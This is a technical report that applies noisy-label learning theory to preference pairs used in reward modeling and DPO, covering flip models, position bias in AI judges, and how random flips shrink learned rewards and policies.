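# Noisy-label learning theory applied to pairwise preference data

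## Preference pairs, reward models and flipped labels

Developers of chat assistants usually train a language model partly on comparisons between responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes responses like the winner more likely. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses, and a label marking one response as better. Some labels are wrong, for example because an annotator clicked the wrong button or picked the longer answer without checking it. Noisy-label learning, a branch of machine-learning theory whose basic model dates from 1988, studies how much a classifier can still learn when some of its training labels are false. Researchers have been applying its methods to preference pairs since about 2024.

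Comparisons became popular because people find them easier to give than scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched two short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which looked better. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. With language models, annotators compare texts instead of clips. Besides humans, labels can come from a reward model trained on earlier comparisons or from an AI judge, according to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Preference training remains a standard stage in developing language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, places it between fine-tuning on example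 responses and reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter version, preference training raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7.

### From rewards to probabilities

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that each wins. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952; it has long served for ranking sports players. The model gives each response a single number, its reward r. The probability p that response a beats response b is

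p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a has reward 2.0 and b has reward 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so annotators should pick a three times out of four. Doubling the difference to 2.2 raises the probability to 0.90. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

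The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption by giving each response a single reward. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. More generally, ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the model has nine free parameters to fit them all.

A reward model is a neural network, often a language model with one extra layer, that reads a prompt and a response and puts out r. Fitting it to pairs means choosing the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write z for the margin: the reward of the response that the label marks as better, minus the reward of the other. The probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice is σ(z), and the loss on the pair is

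−log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.29 at a margin of 1.1, 0.69 at zero (where the model scores both responses equally), 1.39 at −1.1 and about 5 at −5. As the model disagrees more strongly with the label, the loss grows almost linearly. The slope of this curve determines how strongly a pair affects the model in training. Its size is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.25 at a margin of 1.1 and 0.75 at −1.1. Pairs on which the model and the label disagree therefore have the most influence, which is desirable as long as the label is right.

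Suppose annotators choose a over b with probability p, and let z = r(a) − r(b). The average loss on that pair is −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z). Its derivative in z is σ(z) − p, which is zero only when σ(z) = p, where the loss is minimized. A reward model with enough data and flexibility therefore learns how often a wins, not just whether it usually wins.

### Dropping the reward model

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is a tool for the next step. The developer trains the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy and writes π, to produce responses with high reward. Left alone, the policy would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. (The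 penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from a known fact: the best policy for that objective has a closed form,

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible text. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

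r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same Z, and on subtraction it cancels:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)).

The last step is to replace π* with the policy being trained, call the right-hand side z when a is the recorded winner, and minimize −log σ(z) as before. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same loss as the reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. For example, if β = 0.5 and the policy has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, both relative to the reference, the margin is 0.5 · log 4 ≈ 0.69, and the policy in effect predicts that a wins two times out of three.

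DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. Gao and colleagues point out that the proof of DPO's near-optimality assumes a large dataset of noise-free pairs.

### The same problem as classification

Both losses fit the template of binary classification, which statisticians have studied for decades. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the correspondence. A binary classifier scores an input and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. For preferences, the input is a prompt with a pair of responses (a, b), and the label c is +1 if a is the better response and −1 if b is. The score is r(a) − r(b), where r is either a reward model's output or DPO's β log(π/π_ref). The margin is the label times the score, z = c · (r(a) − r(b)), and it is positive when the model and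 label agree.

The loss can now be any function ℓ(z) that is smaller when the model agrees with the label than when it disagrees. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) gives reward modeling and DPO, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) gives SLiC, and the squared loss (z − 1)² gives IPO. We can therefore apply existing results on how losses behave when labels are wrong. The one difference between pairs and ordinary inputs is that swapping a and b reverses the label.

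The average of the loss over the distribution of pairs and labels is the risk:

R(r) = E[ℓ(c · (r(a) − r(b)))].

Training minimizes the average loss over the pairs in the dataset, which is an estimate of the risk. If a model has margins of 2, 0.5 and −1 on three equally likely pairs, the logistic losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, and the risk is 0.64. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a pair the model puts in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so the risk under that loss is one third. Reversing the label of the first pair changes its margin to −2 and raises the logistic risk to 1.30, though the model has not changed.

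### What counts as a flip

The clean label of a pair is the preference before any error. The recorded label, written c̃, is the label in the dataset. A flip occurs when the two differ.

Even a clean preference label is partly random. When p = 0.75, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly still picks the lower-reward response one time in four. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, treat that variation as part of the clean data and use "noise" only for an additional error in the labeling process. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues count a preference as noisy whenever it contradicts the ordering of a trusted reward model, so the same annotator would be wrong on 25 percent of such pairs. The flip rate ε of classical theory is the probability of the additional error only. A paper that reports "30 percent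 noise" may be using either definition, and the difference is large for datasets with many pairs of nearly equal reward.

Under symmetric noise every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the pair and whichever response deserves to win. An annotator produces it by slips that have nothing to do with the content: a careless click, or two responses that end up in swapped positions, to use the examples in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). If p is the clean probability that a wins, the recorded probability q adds up two routes to a recorded win, a true win that survives and a true loss that flips:

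q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Christiano and colleagues built a constant flip rate into their reward model. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so ε is 0.05 and q is 0.05 + 0.9p. They reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate even when the difference in reward is very large, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model the chance of an error shrinks toward zero. Most of the theory of robust preference training also assumes a constant flip rate. For instance, *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes one flip rate below one half for the entire dataset.

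Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends on the clean label, with rate ε₊ when a is better and ε₋ when b is better. A judge that favors the response it reads first behaves this way if a is always shown first, because it seldom errs when a is better and often errs when b is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two language models as judges and found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. The sample is small, and we can't calculate ε₊ or ε₋ from these counts without knowing which responses were better, but GPT-4o-mini's errors fairly clearly favor the first response.

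*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme annotator, who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer is always in the first position, ε₊ is 0 and ε₋ is 1. Every row then has the same label, and no method can recover a preference from the data. The theory excludes this case by limiting the error rates. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, require ε₊ + ε₋ to be below 1, and Nishimori and colleagues require each rate to be below one half.

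Pair-dependent noise is the remaining case, in which the flip rate varies with the content of the pair. A tired annotator will mix up two long, almost equally good essays more often than a good answer and a page of gibberish. Menon and colleagues expect human annotators in general to make more errors on harder cases. Preference data gives this some support. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset with several annotators per pair, and found that strong preferences were more likely than weak ones to match a held-out annotator's choice. That test covered only pairs on which the other annotators already agreed, and it cannot separate extra errors from the randomness of a close call.

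Such errors can also occur when one answer is clearly better. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, mention AI judges that favor wordy answers with factual errors. Such a judge is reliable when the better answer is longer but unreliable when it is shorter, even if the difference in quality is obvious. Pan and colleagues hold that noise in preference data is typically pair-dependent. Yet most algorithms in the classical field were built for simpler noise, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The survey calls class-conditional noise "asymmetric" and uses "instance-dependent" for what this report calls pair-dependent noise.

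Papers commonly report 20 to 40 percent noise in real preference data. Gao and colleagues gave that range in 2024, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it, but it is unclear how well the figure measures label flips.

### What the classical theory asks

Developers care about the clean risk R, which is the average loss over the clean labels c. But they can estimate only the recorded risk R̃ from the dataset, which is the same average with c̃ in place of c. The classical question is whether minimizing R̃ can give the same result as minimizing R.

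Noise tolerance can be defined more or less strictly. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses a common definition, under which a loss is noise-tolerant if the minimizers of the noisy and clean risks classify equally well on clean data. For preference pairs, this only requires the reward model to score the better response higher, but the policy also depends on how much higher. In the closed form above, the policy depends exponentially on the reward. With β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1.1 multiplies the odds of a against b by 9, relative to the reference policy, while a difference of 0.55 multiplies them by 3. Two reward models can therefore both rank the pair correctly and lead to quite different policies.

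Natarajan and colleagues assumed the flip rates were known and asked whether the loss can be altered so that its average over the recorded labels equals the clean risk, the average of the original loss over clean labels. Menon and colleagues let the flip rate vary from one input to the next and asked when the ordering is preserved even when the rates are unknown.

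## Writing noisy pairs as a classification problem

Every remedy for noisy labels assumes something about how labels get flipped, so anyone with a preference dataset has to decide first which noise model fits it. Class-conditional noise, where the flip rate depends on the clean label, is harder to interpret for pairs than for ordinary examples. The class of a preference pair is +1 if the better response comes first and −1 if it comes second, so swapping the two responses changes the class. In spam filtering, the class is a property of the message itself and doesn't depend on order.

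### What swapping does to a pair

Take a pair (a, b) with label c and write it as (b, a). The label becomes −c, because the winner now stands in the other position. The score changes sign too, since r(b) − r(a) is the negative of r(a) − r(b). The margin is the product of label and score, so the two minus signs cancel:

(−c) · (r(b) − r(a)) = c · (r(a) − r(b)).

The loss on the pair therefore stays the same, whatever the loss function. The same holds for DPO, which also gives each response its own reward.

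Preference datasets often store each row as a chosen response followed by a rejected one, which makes every label +1. An ordinary classifier trained on only one label would learn to predict that label for every input. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores each response separately, so it cannot favor whichever response comes first.

Many AI judges instead read both responses in one prompt, and nothing forces their score to change sign when the responses are swapped. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) studied one such evaluator. It picked the preferred response in 94.9 percent of test pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, but the preferred response always came first in that test. When the researchers tried both orders, the evaluator chose whichever response came first in 75.8 percent of pairs. They split its score s(a, b)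 into a content part, ½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)], and an order part, ½[s(a, b) + s(b, a)]. The order part is zero for a reward model. For this evaluator it was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, even though the responses had come in random order during training.

### Reducing two flip rates to one

AI annotators can have different flip rates for the two positions. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI preference labels agreed with human ones 63.03 percent of the time when the human favorite came first and 69.30 percent when it came second. If we treat the human choice as the clean label, ε₊ is about 0.37 and ε₋ about 0.31. (Both figures are probably too high as flip rates, because human choices between similar responses are themselves partly chance.)

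If the class is only a position, perhaps this difference doesn't matter. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, made that argument in one sentence: symmetric and class-conditional noise are equivalent for preferences because swapping the responses changes the true label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, present the equivalence as a main result, and the 2025 version of their work contains a proof. Let π be the share of pairs whose first response is the clean winner (here a proportion, not a policy). The claim is that class-conditional noise with rates ε₊ and ε₋, both below one half, amounts to symmetric noise with the single rate

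ε̄ = π·ε₊ + (1 − π)·ε₋.

The proof uses a fair coin toss for each pair. On heads, the two responses swap places, and both the clean label and the recorded label reverse. This leaves every margin unchanged, so the risk of any reward function stays the same.

The coin flip also balances the classes. A pair ends up with clean label +1 if it started with +1 and was not swapped, which has probability π/2, or if it started with −1 and was swapped, which has probability (1 − π)/2. The total probability of a clean +1 label is therefore one half.

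A swap reverses both the clean and the recorded label, so a wrong label stays wrong. The probability that a pair has clean label +1 and a wrong recorded label is therefore πε₊/2 + (1 − π)ε₋/2. Dividing by one half, the probability of clean label +1, gives ε̄, and the same calculation for clean label −1 also gives ε̄. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that we can treat the noise as symmetric, and they apply symmetric losses, which are robust to symmetric flips without an estimate of the flip rate.

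### A case where the order reverses

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, 1,000 times and always see A first. A is the clean winner 600 times, so p = 0.6. Now let noise reverse 40 percent of A's wins and none of B's. That turns 240 wins for A into wins for B, and the dataset contains 360 wins for A and 640 for B. The general formula from Menon and colleagues gives the same answer:

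q = (1 − ε₊)p + ε₋(1 − p) = 0.6 · 0.6 + 0 = 0.36.

The reduction predicts a different result. Since π is 0.6, ε̄ = 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. Symmetric noise at that rate would reverse 144 of A's wins and 96 of B's, leaving A with 552 wins, or q = 0.552. Both datasets contain 240 errors, but A is ahead under symmetric noise and far behind in the other dataset.

This satisfies the result's stated conditions, since both rates are below one half and neither depends on the pair. A symmetric loss does not help either. Under the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), which Nishimori and colleagues recommend, a reward model that puts A ahead by 1 has a risk of 0.454 on clean labels, and one that puts B ahead by 1 has a risk of 0.546, so the model that favors A is better. On recorded labels the risks are 0.565 and 0.435, so training would choose the model that favors B. This contradicts their proposition that the clean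 and recorded risks of a symmetric loss always rank two reward functions in the same order.

Applying the coin tosses to the 1,000 rows shows where the proof goes wrong. About 500 rows now read (A, B) and the rest read (B, A), and A is still the recorded winner in 360 of the 1,000. Of the 500 rows whose clean label is +1, 300 have A as the clean winner, and 40 percent of their labels are wrong. The other 200 have B as the clean winner, and none of their labels are wrong. The flip rate over all 500 is 120/500 = 0.24, which matches the proof, but neither group has that rate.

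The 0.24 is a marginal rate, an average over pairs given the clean label. The robustness theorems require the flip rate to be the same for every input. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, state the classical version, in which labels flip with fixed probabilities "independent of X", the input. After the coin tosses, the flip rate depends on which response is the winner, so the noise is pair-dependent. The proof nonetheless uses a lemma of Natarajan and colleagues that holds only for a constant rate.

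How much damage a fixed display order does depends on how close the pairs are. The recorded order agrees with the clean order for a response in first position only if q is above one half, which means

p > (½ − ε₋) / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋).

With flip rates of 0.4 and 0, the cutoff is 0.83, so a first response whose clean probability p of winning is between 0.5 and 0.83 is more likely to be recorded as the loser. With the rates of 0.37 and 0.31 from *Direct Advantage Regression*, the cutoff is 0.60. If clean labels were never random, p would always be 0 or 1, and any pair of rates below one half would preserve the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, p is near one half whenever two rewards are close.

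Class-conditional noise is easier to correct in ordinary classification. Blanchard and colleagues show that it preserves the ranking of inputs by likelihood ratio and only moves the threshold between the classes, so a developer who knows the noise rates can move the threshold back. A reward model has no adjustable threshold because the swap property fixes its boundary at a reward difference of zero, so the error ends up in the rewards.

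The experiments in the 2025 version do not test for this problem because they use only symmetric noise. Nishimori and colleagues flipped labels at random with a single rate of up to 40 percent, on pairs of digit images and on two language datasets. The abstract of the 2026 journal version repeats that asymmetric noise can be "effectively treated as symmetric noise" but omits the condition on display order that this claim needs.

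### Randomizing the order during annotation

A is ahead again if the same annotators see it first only half the time. They still reverse 40 percent of wins by the response in first position and none by the response in second. When A comes first, its recorded probability of winning is 0.36, as before. When A comes second, it keeps all of its wins and gains 40 percent of B's, so its recorded probability is 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.76. The average is 0.56.

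This works for any pair. With each order equally likely, the average of the two recorded probabilities is

q = ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄)p, where ε̄ = (ε₊ + ε₋)/2.

That is the formula for symmetric noise, with the same rate for every pair. In the example, ε̄ is 0.2, and 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.56. The reduction gives the same rate here because π is one half when the display order is random. So the result of Nishimori and colleagues is correct for data with random display order, as long as the model being trained does not see the order.

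Shuffling the columns after annotation changes where a response appears in the file, but it doesn't correct the errors the annotator made because they saw A first. If a developer shuffles the columns of the 1,000 rows above, A still has 360 wins. Since the margins don't change, shuffling has no effect on a reward model or on DPO.

A developer can show an AI judge every pair in both orders and average its answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recommends this for typed decision models, an alternative to language-model judges, and notes that averaging removes position bias because each response appears once in each position. The remaining symmetric noise still pulls probabilities toward one half, which is why the average above is 0.56 rather than 0.60.

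Randomizing the order helps only if the errors depend on position. Suppose instead that annotators dislike something about A and reverse 40 percent of its wins wherever it appears. The recorded probability that A wins is then 0.36 in both orders, so the average is also 0.36. The annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's makes this kind of error, which is pair-dependent noise and needs other methods.

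### What to inspect in a dataset

The first thing to check is the display order. The documentation should state whether annotators saw the responses in random order, and ideally each row records which response came first. A file with only a chosen and a rejected column does not show which response the annotator saw first.

If the order was recorded, a developer can model the bias directly. *DIAL* (2026) traces Bradley–Terry models with an order effect back to 1977. In the simplest form, the log-odds that a beats b are r(a) − r(b) + δ when a comes first and r(a) − r(b) − δ when it comes second, and we estimate δ along with the rewards. The order must vary for this to work. If A comes first in every comparison, raising δ by 1 and lowering r(A) by 1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot separate the two. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves a similar limit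 for biases toward features of the responses, such as elaboration. There the comparisons don't show how much of a preference is due to quality and how much to bias, so the prior alone determines the split.

Next, calculate how often the response in first position wins. Under random display order, the first response is the clean winner half the time, so its recorded win rate w is

w = ½(1 − ε₊) + ½ε₋, which gives ε₋ − ε₊ = 2w − 1.

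For the annotators in the example, w is 0.3 and the difference is −0.4. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the first response about 60 percent of the time, which would mean a difference of 0.2 if the order was random. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of w is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap this large is easy to detect. A win rate of 50 percent only shows that the two flip rates are equal. A judge that reverses 30 percent of labels in both positions would also produce a 50 percent win rate. If the order was not random, w mixes the quality of the responses with the bias and is a poor measure of either.

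Published figures for position bias vary too much to borrow one from another dataset:

| Source | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *PRIMEAPE* (2026) | Twelve judges, average | Chose the first response in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, the second for 4.2% |
| *BayesJudge* (2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5, on summaries | Of 908 comparisons with inconsistent verdicts, chose the second text in both orders in 794 and the first in one |
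| *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) | 27 runs with several models | Chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time |
| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | Language-model judges from 2026 | No position bias |

The direction of position bias can vary even for a single model. GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second text in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day had first-choice rates of 0.11 and 0.49. So it is best to measure the bias on the labels one plans to train on, and the newest judges may have none.

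The last thing to check is which model wrote each response. If one model's answers always came first, the dataset has the structure of the failed case above, which a developer can detect by counting source models by display position. Source models also matter when the order was random, because judges can favor particular writers. Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and writer in *PRIMEAPE* showed a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points for related models, the largest being GPT-5's for responses by GPT-4. A high win rate for one source does not prove such a bias, since its answers may be better, a problem *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also discusses. To tell the two apart, a developer needs labels for at least a sample of the pairs from someone without the suspected preference.

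## What random flips do to a fitted reward and policy

If a dataset passes those checks, a developer can treat its flips as symmetric, with one rate ε for every pair. The developer must then decide whether training has to recover the order of the responses, their win probabilities, or a policy that favors the better ones by the right amount. Flips at a rate below one half preserve which response is more likely to win, but they distort the win probabilities, and the distortion carries over to the policy.

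### How flips shrink the log-odds

Under symmetric flips, the recorded probability is q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

When ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q increases with p and is above ½ exactly when p is. At ε = ½, every q is ½ and the labels carry no information.

Rewards depend on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which under the Bradley–Terry model equal the difference z between the two rewards. Putting p = σ(z) into the formula and taking the log-odds of q gives the difference that a reward model learns from the recorded labels:

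z̃ = log[((1 − ε)e^z + ε) / (εe^z + 1 − ε)].

At ε = 0.2, a clean probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, so the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Small differences are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. Large ones shrink much more, because z̃ cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε) however large z becomes.

| Clean difference z | Learned at ε = 0.1 | Learned at ε = 0.2 | Learned at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
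| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The cap is the margin at which the effects of correct and flipped labels balance. Suppose response *a* is always better and 20 percent of the labels are flipped. At a margin of 1.39, the model gives *a* a 0.8 probability of winning, so each correct label pushes the margin up with a slope of 0.2 and each flipped label pushes it down with a slope of 0.8. There are four times as many correct labels, so the two effects cancel and the margin stops growing.

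Wang and colleagues simulated a single pair whose better response always wins before flips. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the learned win probability settled near 0.8 when they flipped 20 percent of the labels and near 0.6 when they flipped 40 percent. At those probabilities, a DPO policy with β = 0.5 that starts out equally likely to give either response would choose the better one 94 and 69 percent of the time, respectively. With clean labels, that share would approach 100 percent.

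If we know ε, we can undo the distortion on paper. With a = ε/(1 − ε), Wang and colleagues derive the inverse

z = log[(e^z̃ − a) / (1 − a·e^z̃)],

which turns 1.05 back into 2.20. Near the cap, though, the inverse magnifies small errors. At ε = 0.2, a learned difference of 1.30 corresponds to a clean one of 3.7, and 1.36 corresponds to 4.9.

### Rewards that no longer add up

Random flips can produce preference data that no reward model fits exactly, because a reward model gives each response one number. Ordinary classification does not have this problem. Take three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The clean log-odds are 1 for each neighboring pair and 2 for the outer pair. The neighboring log-odds sum to the outer one, as they must when each response has one reward. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the recorded log-odds are 0.57 for each neighboring pair, which sum to 1.14, but 0.99 for the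 outer pair. No set of three scores can produce all three numbers, so the flipped data no longer follow a Bradley–Terry model.

No single set of rewards can match the flipped labels on all three pairs. If the dataset contains the pairs equally often, minimizing the logistic loss gives rewards of 0, 0.52 and 1.04, which puts the neighbors closer together and the outer pair farther apart than the flipped labels imply. If annotators only compared neighbors, it gives 0, 0.57 and 1.14. The choice of pairs therefore changes which rewards we learn from flipped labels, whereas with clean Bradley–Terry labels it affects only how precisely we learn them.

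The fitted rewards still rank responses correctly when every pair is equally frequent. Where the derivative of the loss is zero, a response's total predicted win probability against the others equals its total recorded win probability. A response with a higher true reward has a higher recorded total, so it gets a higher fitted reward.

When some pairs are compared much more often than others, the fitted reward can rank responses in the wrong order. Let responses a, b, c and d have rewards 5, 4, 2 and 0, and suppose that almost all comparisons are a against d, b against c, and c against d. At ε = 0.2, the recorded log-odds are 1.36 for a against d, close to the cap, and 0.99 each for b against c and c against d. The fit therefore places a 1.36 above d but b 1.97 above d, so b ranks ahead of a although a has the higher reward. The error persists when the other three pairs make up a tenth of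 the data in equal shares. In that case a scores 1.55 and b scores 1.68, even though a beats b in 64 percent of their recorded comparisons.

Public preference datasets rarely contain such chains within one prompt, since many keep only two responses for each. UltraFeedback, for example, has four responses per prompt, but its widely used binarized version keeps two. The problem can still arise across prompts, because the network scores all of them with the same parameters, which have to fit comparisons between similar responses together.

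### What the policy inherits

The best policy under the penalized objective is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so errors in the reward affect the policy's odds exponentially. For the pair with clean log-odds of 2.20 and β = 0.5, a reward fitted to clean labels multiplies the reference policy's odds of a over b by 81. After 20 percent flips, the factor is 8.1. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, the trained policy picks a over b 89 percent of the time instead of 99.

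For small reward differences, random flips have the same effect as raising β. Dividing every reward and β by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so training with β = 0.5 on labels with ε = 0.2 is roughly like training on clean labels with β = 0.83. A developer who tunes β on final response quality may therefore undo much of the damage without knowing that the labels were noisy.

When reward differences vary in size, no single value of β can fully undo the shrinkage that random flips cause. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a difference of 0.5 keeps 59 percent of its size and a difference of 5 keeps 27 percent. The policy then separates very bad responses from good ones less sharply than it should, compared with how it separates good responses from slightly better ones.

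### Losses that reveal order and losses that reveal probability

The effect of flips on a fitted score depends on the loss. If a wins with probability p and the model's score for the pair is z, the average loss is p·ℓ(z) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−z). A loss is classification-calibrated if the z that minimizes this average always has the same sign as p − ½, so the model picks the more probable winner. It is a class-probability loss if we can also calculate p from the minimizing z. The table shows the minimizer for several losses, with an example at ε = 0.2.

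| Loss | Minimizing score | At p = 0.9, clean | After 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| Squared, (z − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Hinge | 1 if p > ½, −1 if p < ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^z) | unlimited, toward the likelier winner | ∞ | ∞ |

The logistic, exponential and squared losses are class-probability losses, and flips change their scores because the scores carry information about the preference probability p. The hinge and sigmoid losses give the same answer with and without flips, but they don't distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.95. A developer who needs to know how strong a preference is has to use a class-probability loss and correct for the flips, but the correction is unnecessary if only the order matters.

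With the squared loss, which IPO uses, random flips multiply the minimizer by exactly 1 − 2ε at every p. Least-squares solutions are linear in their targets, so the fitted rewards shrink by exactly the same factor, whichever pairs the dataset contains. With unlimited data, flips therefore never change the order that the squared loss would have learned from clean labels, and rescaling β removes their effect completely. The clean order can still be wrong, however. In the example with four responses, the squared loss puts b above a even without flips, because 2p − 1 does not add up along a chain either.

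Nishimori and colleagues call a reward rank-preserving if it puts one response above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that minimizing any classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward if the response with the higher true reward is always more likely to win and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. This follows because a calibrated loss gives a score with the same sign as p − ½, where p is the probability that the first response wins, and the true reward difference also has that sign.

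The gap is in the first step, which relies on a 2006 theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe about classifiers that can give each pair any score. But a reward model can only score a pair by the difference between two rewards. The four responses are a counterexample. The logistic loss is calibrated, and the responses' recorded probabilities satisfy both conditions when the rarer pairs make up a tenth of the data, yet minimizing the loss ranks b above a.

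The conclusion still holds in the cases that matter most to their method. With the logistic loss and clean Bradley–Terry labels, the true rewards are the minimizer. With the sigmoid loss, multiplying correctly ordered rewards by a large number brings the average loss arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any scoring of the pairs could reach, so restricting the scores to reward differences does not raise that lowest value. The same is true of the ramp loss, which is flat beyond a margin of 1 in either direction. For the logistic loss on flipped labels, however, the theorem guarantees nothing about the order.

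### A weak kind of improvement

Nishimori and colleagues show that if the fitted reward r is rank-preserving, the policy proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β) has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

Let w be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. This ratio is e^(r/β) divided by a constant, so it is larger for better responses. Its average under the reference policy is 1, so the gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between w and the true reward. This covariance is positive because w and the true reward rise together.

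A positive covariance can still be tiny. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy chooses with equal probability among three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Each reward function in the table below is rank-preserving and gives an improvement in the theorem's sense.

| Learned rewards | Probabilities of the three responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
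| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 0, 0.52, 1.04 (fitted with ε = 0.2) | 0.08, 0.24, 0.68 | 1.59 |
| 0, 1, 2 (true rewards) | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 1.85 |

Flips remove about 30 percent of the gain this policy could have had, and the theorem does not capture this reduction. The theorem also cannot be used to rank two methods that both preserve the order, so it gives no reason to prefer a robust loss over one that only shrinks the rewards.

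A developer could make β very small, so that the policy almost always picks the top response and only the order of the rewards matters. But a small β also weakens the penalty that keeps the policy away from odd responses the reward model overrates.

### Why DPO gets worse even though the order survives

If flips preserve the more probable winner, plain logistic training should keep ranking pairs correctly. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, prove a version of this for cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss. With K classes, the optimal classifier is as accurate after symmetric flips as before if the flip rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is one half for two classes. They argue that later papers misread an earlier result, which showed that symmetric losses are robust and that cross-entropy is not symmetric.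 Cross-entropy can still be robust because symmetry is sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

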